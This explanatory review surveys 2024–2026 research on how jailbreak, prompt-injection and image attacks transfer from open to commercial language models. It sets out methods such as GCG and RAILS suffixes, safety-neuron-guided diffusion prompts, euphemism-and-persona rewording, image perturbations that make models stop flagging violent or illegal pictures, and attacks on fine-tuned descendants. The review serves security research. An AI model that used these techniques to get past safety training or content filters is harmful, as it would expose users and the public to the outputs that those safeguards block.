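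The lowest published rates come from prompt injection, a related attack in which the attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and tries to make the agent follow them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) computed GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. On that model, suffixes made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time and universal ones 47.5%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time, even though the comparison left out cases in which the search had failed on the source model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with 7.7% for universal suffixes.

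Attacks written in readable text can transfer just as poorly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) collected injections that people wrote in a public competition and reran the successful ones on other models. Of those that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some recent papers on suffixes make transfer look more effective because they still test old models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) computed a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were low. The commercial targets in *SALSA* (November 2026) are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

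### Papers that report high transfer

RAILS, a search developed by Nurlanov and colleagues, swaps tokens at random and keeps the swaps that make the source model more likely to open its reply agreeably. It needs the model's raw scores but not its gradients, so it can attack several models at once even if they divide text into tokens differently. For each request, RAILS keeps up to 20 prompts that worked on the source models and tries them all on the target. Nurlanov and colleagues report success rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo.

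These three figures come from two sets of prompts. The first two are for prompts computed on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen, which reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised that to 22.0% but lowered the other two to 61.0% and 41.5%. All the transfer rates are multiples of 1/41, which implies that the test used only 41 requests and that the attack succeeded on four more of them on GPT-4 Turbo. That is too few to show that a more varied set of source models caused the improvement.

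Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues took a different approach in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (August 2026). They used LLaDA, an open diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order, whereas an ordinary chatbot writes from left to right. This let them fix a harmful answer in place and have LLaDA fill in a question that would lead to it. They first identified LLaDA's "safety neurons", the small share of internal units that react most strongly to harmful requests. As the model filled in the blanks, they favoured words that activated those neurons least. This method requires access to the model's internals, but not to its gradients. They also tried using gradients, but found them too weak to change the chosen words.

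The attack generated 20 prompts per request and sent the best five to each target. It counted as a success if any of the five produced a harmful answer. On 1,000 requests from the JailBreakV-28K set, it succeeded 52.4% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 69.9% on GPT-5.4 Nano and 71.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 100 requests from the StrongREJECT set, the rates were 32%, 57% and 68%.

The prompts achieved part of that success without guidance from the safety neurons. Dumitrescu and colleagues replaced explicit words with euphemisms and put each request in a template that casts the chatbot as a character. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, unguided prompts succeeded 23% of the time with the original wording and 53% with the euphemisms. Adding the guidance raised this to 84%, so the rewording and the guidance contributed about 30 points each. On Llama-3-8B, the three rates were 6%, 43% and 86%. The paper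 doesn't report this breakdown for Claude Haiku 4.5, or a success rate for plain requests to it.

Starting from ready-made jailbreaks raises the same problem. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write jailbreak prompts, then used the gradients of Qwen2.5-14B to improve them. They optimised the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, then converted the result back into text. This conversion lowered the success rate by about 7 points on average. One version of the attack searched for inputs that most reliably produced harmful answers, and the other for inputs where small changes had a large effect on the model's behaviour.

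The two versions succeeded 16.1% and 25.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23.4% and 35.6% on GPT-4.1, and 28.9% and 43.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reached 34.1% and 48.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, where the ready-made prompts had already worked 21.4% of the time, so the computation added roughly 13 to 27 points on that open model. Without a matching starting rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, we can't tell how much the computation contributed to the 16.1% and 25.5%. Wu and colleagues caution that they didn't separate the effects of filters, model size and safety training.

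### How much of the conflict remains

The reported rates for commercial models run from zero to above 80%. The experiments differ in almost every respect that affects a success rate:

| Attack and target | Success rate | Tries | Judge | Plain requests | Other wording added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 15 | HarmBench | 5% | None |
| GCG on GPT-4o | 15% | 15 | HarmBench | 7% | None |
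| RAILS on GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | 20 | HarmBench type | Not given | None |
| RAILS on GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 20 | HarmBench type | Not given | None |
| Adaptive on Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 15 | HarmBench | 5% | Long template |
| Diffusion attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% to 52.4% | 5 | Qwen3Guard | Not given | Euphemisms and a persona |

RAILS doesn't really conflict with Luo and Han's results. Luo and Han also found GPT-3.5 very easy to attack. GCG succeeded on 99% of requests, and repeating the plain request 15 times succeeded on 56%. On GPT-4 Turbo, RAILS reached 22.0% with 20 tries, close to HarmBench's 21.0% for transferred GCG on the same version. RAILS's high headline figure therefore comes mainly from the choice of target.

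The diffusion attack's results are harder to explain away. It had fewer tries than the attacks in Luo and Han's study, so giving it an equal number would probably widen the difference. Changing only the requests moved its success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 20 points, but even the lower rate was 32%. Haiku is also Anthropic's small model, and no study has run this attack and GCG on the same Claude model under the same rules.

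The judges may account for some of the difference. Qwen3Guard labels an answer safe or unsafe, while HarmBench's judge checks whether the answer carries out the requested behaviour. Dumitrescu and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion attack's prompts can drift from the original request, so an answer could be unsafe without being what the attacker originally wanted.

Judges also seem to disagree more about readable attacks than about suffixes. Nguyen and colleagues scored their attacks on Vicuna with both the content judge and a trained classifier. The classifier gave GCG 36% and the content judge gave it 34%, but for the nested-fiction attack the classifier gave 0% and the content judge 32%, even though each request had only one answer to judge. The highest rates on recent models come from readable attacks, so comparisons between papers with different judges are least reliable for those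 results.

Even so, the diffusion study's own breakdown holds the target and the judge constant, and guidance from LLaDA's internals added 31 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is evidence of transfer from an open model to a commercial one. Gibberish suffixes mostly fail on recent commercial models, but that conclusion does not extend to every white-box attack.

### The newest models

Luo and Han left the most capable commercial models out of their main experiments because the attacks had almost never worked on them in trial runs. This made sense for a study comparing defences, since a defence can't reduce a success rate that is already near zero. But if other researchers choose targets the same way, published transfer rates will be higher than the rates on the most capable models.

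The few results for larger recent models mostly come from readable attacks that learn from a source model's answers and don't use its gradients. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trained an attacker to hold conversations of several turns, using only Llama-3.1-8B as its practice target, and then replayed the conversations unchanged on commercial models. On HarmBench requests, the success rates were:

| Target | One try | Ten tries |
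|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 89.9% |

CoFiBreak's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 rises by nearly 40 points between one try and ten, which is larger than many of the disagreements between papers. Crescendo, an existing method that escalates a conversation gradually, reached 10.7% with one try and 40.9% with ten on the same model, so CoFiBreak's training gave it only a modest advantage.

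*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 simulated conversations that had received the highest harm score on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and tested them on commercial models. Seven (17.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and six (15%) on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They worked far more often on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because all 40 had already succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, these percentages aren't comparable with success rates measured over all harmful requests.

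A model's reasoning setting can matter as much as its generation. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained prompt-injection attackers on OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B, and tested them on 100 new goals. Against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attackers succeeded up to 45% of the time when the model reasoned at low effort, but never at medium effort. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one attacker's success rate rose from 59% at low effort to 91% at medium. The attackers never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 at either level. More reasoning therefore doesn't protect every model, but tests with reasoning off, like Luo and Han's, may not predict how a model behaves with it on.

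The available transfer result for GPT-5.6 is between two commercial models in the same family. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a prompt-injection attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra and then used it on GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's most robust model. The attacker succeeded 2.9% of the time with one try and 7.3% with ten. This shows some transfer between closely related models, but it doesn't show how well an attack from an open model would work.

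As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results for an attack computed on an open model and tried on Claude Fable or GPT-6. None of these studies includes Gemini 4 either. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol directly and found no universal jailbreaks for them, but many for Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse, so a transferred attack that worked on half the requests in every area would not have counted.

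## Why do attacks through images transfer less readily than attacks through text?

Gradient search quickly finds images that jailbreak open models, but these images rarely work on other models. Text suffixes computed on the same kind of model transfer far more often. The best-supported explanation is that each model converts images into internal numbers in its own way, so an image tuned to one model's conversion has little effect on another model. Some attacks from 2026 overcome this problem on open models, but the evidence on large commercial models is mixed.

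### How an image reaches a language model

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text and answers in text. Open models usually join an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the picture into patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes them alongside the text as if they were extra tokens, although they need not match any token in its vocabulary.

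Models built this way are called adapter models. Early-fusion models instead learn from pictures and text together from the start. Chameleon, an open early-fusion family from Meta, turns each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list.

In an adapter model, the attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels and adjust each one slightly, which avoids the token swaps that make GCG slow. Chameleon converts images into tokens from a fixed list, and this step blocks the gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small substitute for the step and computed gradients through it. On Chameleon-7B, when each image was made for a single request, the attack succeeded on 71.3% of requests, compared with 63.8% for GCG, which needed nearly three times as much computation.

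The success of these images depended heavily on how they were converted into input for the language model. When Rando and colleagues removed the substitute and used Chameleon's normal conversion, the success rate of one version fell from 71.3% to 47.5%, and that of another fell from 70.0% to zero. Only the conversion had changed, not the language model's weights. The images also failed to transfer between Chameleon models.

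### A large search that found almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this kind, on more than 40 open adapter models, including 18 they built themselves. They looked for universal attacks and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were.

The first attacks targeted 30 models one at a time. Every attack broke its source model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even when source and target shared a vision encoder or a language model.

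A common way to improve transfer is to attack several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did with text. Schaeffer and colleagues computed three images, each against a different group of eight models. Each image broke all eight models in its group, even on new requests, but no model outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

They suspect that an image gives the search too much freedom. By their estimate, a 20-token suffix can take at most about 10^100 values, while a 512 by 512 pixel colour image can take about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search could exploit a separate quirk in each of eight models without finding a weakness that a ninth model shares. This would also explain why adding the eighth model took no noticeable extra work.

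Building a vision-language model often accidentally undoes part of the language model's safety training, so the targets were fairly easy and strong safety training can't explain why the images failed. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they write that a different search might have changed their findings considerably.

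### Transfer between near-copies

The exceptions all involved models that were almost the same. In one test, four models started from the same vision encoder, language model and random projector. The first was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus extra data. An image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model scored about 87.5% with the same image.

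Further training also weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues made an attack image using a model that had completed one pass through its training data, then tested the image on later versions of the same model. By the third pass, the score had dropped from about 87.5% to about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model scored without an attack.

A third test produced no transfer. Its two models also started out identical, but in one the projector and language model were trained together, while in the other the projector was first trained alone. That early stage gives the second model a different projector by the time its language model starts to change. The result suggests that the projector matters more for transfer than the networks on either side of it.

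Attacking many near-copies together worked much better. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight of nine closely related models and used the ninth as the target. The images came close to the maximum score on the target, except when it was the model whose projector had been trained first. An outsider would struggle to repeat this against a commercial system because it requires several near-copies of the target.

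### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that the important difference is between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation, the numbers that the model computes from the input. They start with a simplified network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here x is the input, φ(x) is its representation as a vector of H numbers, and w is a vector of H weights. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, which gives the output.

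A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix (a transformation that can be undone). Its output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)), which equals w · φ(x) because Q and its inverse cancel. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, though their representations and weights differ.

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both networks output w · φ(x + δ), so the attack transfers perfectly.

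Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector d to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, and the second's changes by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals w · (Qd). These changes are generally different. They match for every d only if Qᵀw = w, meaning the two representations line up in the direction that determines the output.

The strongest attack of a given length points along w, so d is a multiple of w. Dividing its effect on the target by its effect on the source gives the transfer ratio:

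R = w · (Qw) / |w|²

If Q is a rotation, Qw has the same length as w, and R is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. R is 1 if the rotation leaves w unchanged, 0 if it turns w by a right angle, and negative if it turns w further. When R is negative, the attack pushes the target's output in the wrong direction.

For a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√H in size. More exactly, the average of |R| is close to √(2/(πH)) when H is large.

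With two dimensions, the average would be 64%. Many language models with seven or eight billion weights use vectors of 4,096 numbers, for which the average is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 1.2%. Half the time, the effect has the wrong sign. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound under which the chance of carrying over 10% or more of the effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion. These percentages measure the change in the output, not attack success rates.

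### Experiments with internal attacks

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models using soft prompts, which are sets of computed vectors that enter a model directly, bypassing its vocabulary, much as a converted image does. They computed soft prompts of 80 vectors and tried them on other models with the same vector length. Across eight models from several developers, the prompts mostly had no effect on models other than their source. The prompts were unreliable even on their source, where results varied a lot between random seeds. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude.

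Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Fine-tuning one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saving copies during training produced a set of 13 models. Many prompts worked as well on the others as on their source model. The internal vectors of these models were nearly parallel, with an average cosine above 0.9. For independently developed models, the average was below 0.05, about what unrelated directions would give.

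A second similarity measure, CKA, is less useful here because a high score doesn't show that internal attacks will transfer. CKA compares which inputs each model represents as similar to one another, and it ignores rotation. Two networks that differ only by a random rotation would therefore get a perfect score, even though almost none of an internal attack would transfer between them. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99.

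Gupta and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on pairs of adapter models and tested them on 14 others, with no image in the input. Success rates on the new models ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the language model was from the same family. The models came from Prismatic, the collection that supplied most of the models in the 2024 image experiments. This is the most direct evidence that text attacks transfer more readily than image attacks, because both were tested on roughly the same type of model. The evidence is weaker for recent commercial models, on which suffixes mostly fail too.

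In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues tried to find which part of the model keeps image attacks from transferring. They bypassed the vision encoder and projector by optimising the language model's input vectors directly, and these attacks transferred. When they gave ordinary pictures to different models, no two projectors produced similar vectors. In models with the same underlying language model, though, the representations became similar by the final layer. So related language models seem to respond to the same vectors in similar ways, but their projectors turn the same picture into different vectors.

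### Do real models compute the same function?

The derivation assumes that the two networks give the same answer to every input, which real models don't do. If they did, the same proof would show that image attacks transfer perfectly, because the pixels are also an input that both models share. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating text as the true input of a vision-language model and the image as closer to a change in the model's internal activity. This interpretation is reasonable for adapter models, whose language model learned from text first and received images later through a projector, but the algebra doesn't prove it.

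Their results also show that the assumption fails for text. Identical functions would produce perfect transfer, but the suffixes' success rates range from 0% to 100%.

The assumption is closer to true in the test on image classifiers. The test used ten classifiers that differed only in their random seed and were all about 95% accurate. Changes to the pixels worked on new classifiers about as well as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well, while changes to the internal layers transferred much worse. Attacks on pixels can therefore transfer between models that process pictures in similar enough ways.

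The derivation shows that even if two models behave identically, an internal attack on one can fail on the other. The evidence that image jailbreaks fail to transfer for this reason comes from the projector experiment and from the failed transfer between models whose projectors were trained differently. Both results concern adapter models. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the largest commercial models use early fusion, which they did not test.

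### Fragile images

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's design. They computed attack images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open adapter model, and found that changing its weights by as little as 0.0002 could make an image stop working. Other models differ from LLaVA-1.5-7B by much more than that, so the image may fail on them too.

The attacks also came to depend on fine detail as the search went on. Midway through, the coarse features of the image mattered most, as they do in natural pictures. Later, removing a single band of fine detail was enough to stop the attack. This resembles how text suffixes overfit in long searches.

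Correcting for this reliance on detail raised transfer only modestly on AdvBench requests, from 35.2% to 43.8% on one version of LLaVA 1.6 and from 25.6% to 27.9% on InstructBLIP. The starting rates are well above the near-zero transfer found in 2024, but the attack averaged dozens of queries per request, and LLaVA 1.6 answers many harmful requests even without an attack.

### UltraBreak

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) most clearly challenges the 2024 result. Its attack, UltraBreak, keeps the search from relying on fragile detail by repeatedly moving, rotating and resizing the image and by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also accepts any answer close in meaning to the intended one, while earlier attacks aimed for exact words. The finished images contain shapes that look like letters.

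Cui and colleagues computed one image on a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and used it for every request. On AdvBench, requests with the image succeeded 52.2% of the time on average across five other open models, compared with 6.0% for plain requests. On two other sets of requests, the image's average success rates were higher (71.1% and 58.5%), but plain requests also succeeded more often (40.6% and 35.1%).

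The image wasn't the only change, because UltraBreak also rewrites the text of the request. The new wording asks for a list of steps and dictates how the answer should begin. For four of the five targets, Cui and colleagues report how well this wording worked on AdvBench without the image:

| Target | Plain request | New wording only | New wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
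| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the attack's success came almost entirely from the wording. On the other three models, the image added between 28 and 62 points. Two of those three belong to the same family as the source model, although their developers trained them separately, and the third, GLM, comes from a different family. This is real transfer from a single source model, which the 2024 experiments had not found even with eight source models.

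UltraBreak's transfer to other models depended heavily on its restrictions on the image. Without them, it still succeeded 63.3% of the time on its source model, but only 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM. This fits the suggestion that image attacks transfer poorly when the image can vary too freely.

The results on commercial models are much weaker:

| Target | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
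| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The paper's main results cover the first three models, which are all small or old. UltraBreak averaged 32.3% on them, compared with 20.0% for plain requests. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which implies about 50 requests per model and a gain of five to seven requests on each. Cui and colleagues report no test of the new wording alone on commercial models, so the wording could account for some or all of the 12-point gain.

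The requests were also milder, because Cui and colleagues removed the most harmful ones from this test, partly to avoid being banned by the providers. The baselines for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that many of the remaining requests were barely harmful. In Luo and Han's tests, plain requests succeeded on only 5% of goals against the older Claude Sonnet 4, even with 15 tries.

UltraBreak gained about one request on GPT-5 and lost about five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance could easily produce either difference. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results to model size, because the targets are probably far larger than the source model. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger source and worsened with a larger target. Nobody has tested whether a much larger source model would close the gap.

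### A later result on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of UltraBreak. A different attack, from *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), has produced higher numbers on newer models. It first computes two images that each break Qwen3-VL-8B, then searches for a curve between them along which every intermediate image also works. This gives the attacker a range of images to choose from.

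The attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful request inside a picture, succeeded 17.3% and 19.7% of the time, respectively. These rates are averages over five runs, so repeated tries don't raise them.

But the method uses feedback from the target, so this isn't pure transfer. For each target, it trains two small classifiers on the target's responses to earlier attack images. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. The search then favours images that score well on both. An attacker can do this with ordinary access to a commercial model, so the threat is realistic, but the result doesn't show how well an image made without feedback from the target would do. On the open model InternVL3.5-8B, removing either classifier lowered the success rate from 70.0%, to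 54.9% in one case and 39.3% in the other.

Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for plain requests to the two commercial models. This omission matters because their test set includes financial advice, legal opinions and health questions. Cui and colleagues dropped these topics from one of their own test sets because it is debatable whether the answers are harmful. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded 59.8% of the time for financial advice but 20.6% for illegal activity, which was still higher than FigStep's 4.5% for illegal activity.

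The same study re-tested the FORCE method, which uses no feedback from the target. Images computed on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% on Gemma-3-12B, where plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time. This is far more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found, and it's hard to say why. The models are newer, and the main experiments made images for particular requests, which is easier than finding one image that works for all of them. The set-ups clearly differ in other ways too. Without the curve, the attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded only 28.7% of the time on its own source model, whereas the 2024 searches broke every model they attacked.

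### Attacks on the content of a picture

Attacks through images transfer very well when the aim is to make a model misidentify a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made faint changes to photographs so that models would describe a different scene. They computed the changes on three open CLIP encoders, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the target's description close enough to its description of the intended scene.

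The quality of the attack also mattered. An earlier method, which matched the altered photograph to the intended scene using only the encoder's last layer, averaged only 36.2% with the same three encoders. Nie and colleagues matched the photograph and scene across several late layers and added random variation during the search.

These attacks don't overcome a refusal, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of jailbreaks, but they do show that using images doesn't in itself prevent transfer. A likely reason is that every vision-language model has to represent what a picture shows, however it is built. If one encoder represents an altered image as a market scene, others probably will too. A jailbreak image that works through arbitrary internal numbers doesn't rely on content that all models must represent. This would also explain why FigStep's written requests work on many models,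 and why UltraBreak's images transferred better once they contained letter-like shapes.

Causing a model to misidentify a picture can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues asked two commercial models to flag pictures showing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes. Faint changes to the pictures cut the share that GPT-5.5 flagged from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged from 65.7% to 1.0%.

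## Which models share weaknesses with each other?

Text attacks transfer more readily between models that represent text in similar ways, and a fine-tuned model inherits many of the original model's weaknesses. Similarity predicts transfer only roughly, though. Some very different models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and training a model specifically to resist attacks can change its weaknesses without changing most of its behaviour.

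The broadest evidence on similarity comes from *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), which compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the method and results in detail.

### Measuring similarity

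Two models' internal vectors often have different lengths, so they can't be compared directly. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts have similar vectors in each model. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the vector for the last token of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the nearest vectors. The similarity of two models is the number of entries that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

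Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake | Bake a cake |
| Bake a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Write a poem | Write a song | Write a song |
| Write a song | Write a poem | Bake a cake |

The models agree on the first three entries and disagree on the last, which adds two different entries. They therefore share three of five distinct entries, for a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.

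When each list has 100 neighbours, a similarity of s means that two models share 200s/(1 + s) neighbours per prompt on average. A score of 0.5 therefore means about 67 shared neighbours, and the 20 models rarely scored higher. Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour per prompt.

Like CKA, the score ignores rotation, but this matters less for text attacks because both models receive the same words. The prompts were harmless so that the score would not simply reflect which requests both models refuse.

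### Jailbreak strength

The second predictor is how well a jailbreak works on its source model. Angell and colleagues applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They collected ten answers to each input from each model and used the StrongREJECT judge to score every answer from 0 to 1.

They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the source model's ten answers. They counted it as a success on the target if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5. An input that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals therefore has a strength of only 0.1 on the source model, but would count as a success on a target. For nearly one in five inputs, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

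Transfer was measured with the AUROC, which shows how well an input's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. It is the chance that a random input that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random input that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

Suppose two inputs that work on the target had strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source, and three that fail had strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The success was stronger on the source in five of the six pairings of a success with a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

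A high AUROC means that the source is a good guide to which inputs work on the target, even if few do. It doesn't measure the success rate. Only two of the five inputs worked in the example, and a robust target could have an AUROC near 1 even if only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on it.

### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Twenty models make 380 combinations of source and target. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which leaves 190 results. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, so high similarity went with shared weaknesses in this sample. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so models sometimes shared weaknesses without being similar.

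One likely reason is that some types of attack work on many models and others on hardly any. The 10,329 inputs can then rank in much the same order on two models that have little else in common.

In a talk about the paper, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. It was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, so similarity might matter more in larger models. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs, and three of the six are Llama models of the same size. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, so the correlation is probably somewhat stronger here than it would be on new models.

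Averaging the two directions of transfer also hides whether one is harder than the other. This matters for commercial systems because attackers usually transfer attacks from a weaker open model to a better-defended target.

### Raising similarity on purpose

Models from the same family often have similar representations and share training data and safety training, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which of these makes attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models from different families and used distillation to change how similar the two models in each pair were. Before the attacks, they trained the source model to imitate the target model's answers.

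The source model was fine-tuned on the target's answers to harmless requests. It never saw how the target responds to harmful ones, so shared safety data can't explain the result. The fine-tuning data also included refusals that the source model itself had written, because harmless answers alone would have damaged its safety training.

Training Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B raised the similarity score the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to 59. The score rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Transfer from source to target increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes computed on the source model.

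The increases mean different things in the two tests. In the first, distillation changed which jailbreaks were strong on the source model, and the strong ones were then more often ones that also worked on the target. The jailbreaks and the target stayed the same, so no jailbreak could have become more effective against the target. In the second test, the attacker computed new suffixes on the distilled model, and these worked better on the target than equally strong suffixes from the original model. The second test is closer to what an attacker would do, and it is better evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models and around 50% or more, in relative terms, for the larger ones.

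This makes it plausible that similarity helps attacks transfer, but only three pairs were tested, and the extra training might have improved transfer in some other way. Robustness also seemed to pass from one model to another. Qwen-2.5 7B almost always complied with AIM, a well-known jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character, while Llama-3.1 8B mostly refused. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to AIM.

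The listener asked whether Qwen had learned this from Llama in particular or whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. Angell replied that the evidence was not enough to distinguish the two. Training the same Qwen model on a different teacher's answers would help. If attacks still transferred better to Llama, imitation of Llama would not explain the improvement. The added refusals may also have contributed to the change on AIM, the only jailbreak for which Angell reported the effect.

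Angell and colleagues conclude more broadly that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just a failure of safety training to generalise. The experiment doesn't establish this. Another listener objected that a model just before and just after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist, but argued that a correlation found with harmless prompts is more impressive because those prompts make the test harder. That is a fair defence of similarity as a predictor, but two models could still score as nearly identical and have different weaknesses.

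### Models fine-tuned from a public model

Companies often build products by fine-tuning a public model on their own data. An attacker who knows which model a company started from can study this parent in full, even if the product's own weights are secret. To measure how much this helps, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned eight released chat models separately on five ordinary datasets for following instructions, mathematics or programming. They then attacked the resulting 40 models with GCG, using 100 AdvBench requests and a content judge.

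The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged across each parent's five descendants. For the last column, the attacker computed suffixes on a group of models without knowing the parent.

| Parent | Suffix computed on the target | Suffix computed on its parent | Parent unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
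| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |
| Average | 49.8 | 21.9 | 13.1 |

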